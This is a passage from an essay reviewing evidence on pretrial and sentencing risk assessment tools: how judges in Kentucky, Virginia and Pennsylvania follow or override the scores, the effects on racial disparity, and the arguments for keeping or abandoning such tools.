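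A 2018 policy change in Philadelphia gives some evidence on that question. The district attorney stopped asking for cash bail for many less serious charges, and the share of defendants released without any conditions rose by about 22%. Ouss and Stevenson (2023), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, found that the change sharply reduced the use of both low cash bail and pretrial supervision. They found no evidence that defendants missed court or committed crimes more often as a result. The study cannot fully separate the effect of bail from that of supervision, and most of the defendants it covers would have been released before trial anyway. For that group, supervision may add burdens without much benefit.

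### How judges use the scores

A tool can predict well and still change little, because the judge makes the final decision. Stevenson studied more than a million cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment compulsory. Judges changed how they set bail after the law, but releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. As Mayson noted, white defendants gained more than Black defendants because of differences between counties.

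A later study of Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, which Pruss summarises, found that judges also treated similar defendants differently, overriding recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This can widen a racial gap even when the tool treats both groups alike. Suppose, for example, that judges used to release 55 of 100 Black defendants and 60 of 100 white defendants with the same moderate risk. The tool now recommends releasing all 200, but judges override it for 35 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. Releases rise to 65 and 80, and the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 15.

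Virginia's sentencing tool was meant to steer low-risk people convicted of drug and property offences away from prison. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that 46% of eligible people scored as low risk in 2016, and that judges varied widely in whether they followed the recommendations. In a separate study, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. The tool also rated young people as high risk, which would have lengthened their sentences if judges had followed it strictly, but judges often departed from it and so reduced this harm.

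Discretion can reduce racial disparity too. Pruss cites a study of a child welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania. Staff who screened calls about possible neglect made the gap between Black and white children smaller than it would have been under the scores alone. They considered the whole case and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. A rule that forced staff to follow the scores would have prevented this, although in Kentucky such a rule might have reduced disparity.

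Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. Simulations such as Kleinberg and colleagues' in New York show what might happen if courts followed the predictions, but they are poor forecasts of what happens when judges receive the predictions as advice.

### The case for abandoning the tools

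In the 2018 statement that Mayson answered, civil rights organisations argued that courts should end money bail without replacing it with risk assessments. For places that already used risk assessments, the organisations set conditions, including that a tool should never recommend detention and that nobody should go to jail before trial without a hearing at which a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence.

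*The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) argues that improving the tools may strengthen the practices reformers want to end. If a court jails someone because of a validated score, the decision looks scientific, and attention shifts from whether the state should jail so many people to whether the score is fair. The paper also argues that the tools move discretion elsewhere instead of removing it. Someone still chooses the label and the cut-off, and officials can change them later. In New Jersey, after police rearrested several released defendants who had faced gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone with those charges, whatever their predicted risk.

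A forecast of crime before trial also leaves out the harm that jail does. Suppose that detaining 100 people prevents 20 crimes before trial but leads to 15 more afterwards, because people lose jobs and homes. Detention then results in five fewer crimes overall, but a court that considers only pretrial risk will act as if there were 20 fewer. Green cites research that pretrial detention makes people more likely to plead guilty and to offend in the long run, and that it does not reduce crime overall.

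Pennsylvania spent nearly a decade on a tool that judges ignore, and Pruss argues that having it lets the state appear to have acted on mass incarceration. Pruss would instead put the effort into measures that do not depend on each judge's cooperation, such as abolishing cash bail and releasing elderly prisoners.

Defenders reply that prediction is already part of sentencing and can be used to send fewer people to prison. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, endorsed diverting lower-risk defendants to lighter sentences (*Assessing Risk*, 2019). Slobogin (2024) argues that a well-designed system built on risk assessment should significantly reduce prison populations.

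The record in Kentucky and Pennsylvania weakens the defenders' case, because large reductions in imprisonment depend on judges acting on low scores. The record does not establish Green's claim about legitimacy, which would require evidence that judges or the public accept more detention because a score supports it. Courts can do a good deal about missed court dates without scores by reminding everyone to appear. Detention for dangerousness is different because, as Mayson argued, judges would still make predictions without a tool. Removing the tool would make those predictions harder to inspect unless the legislature also narrowed the power to detain.
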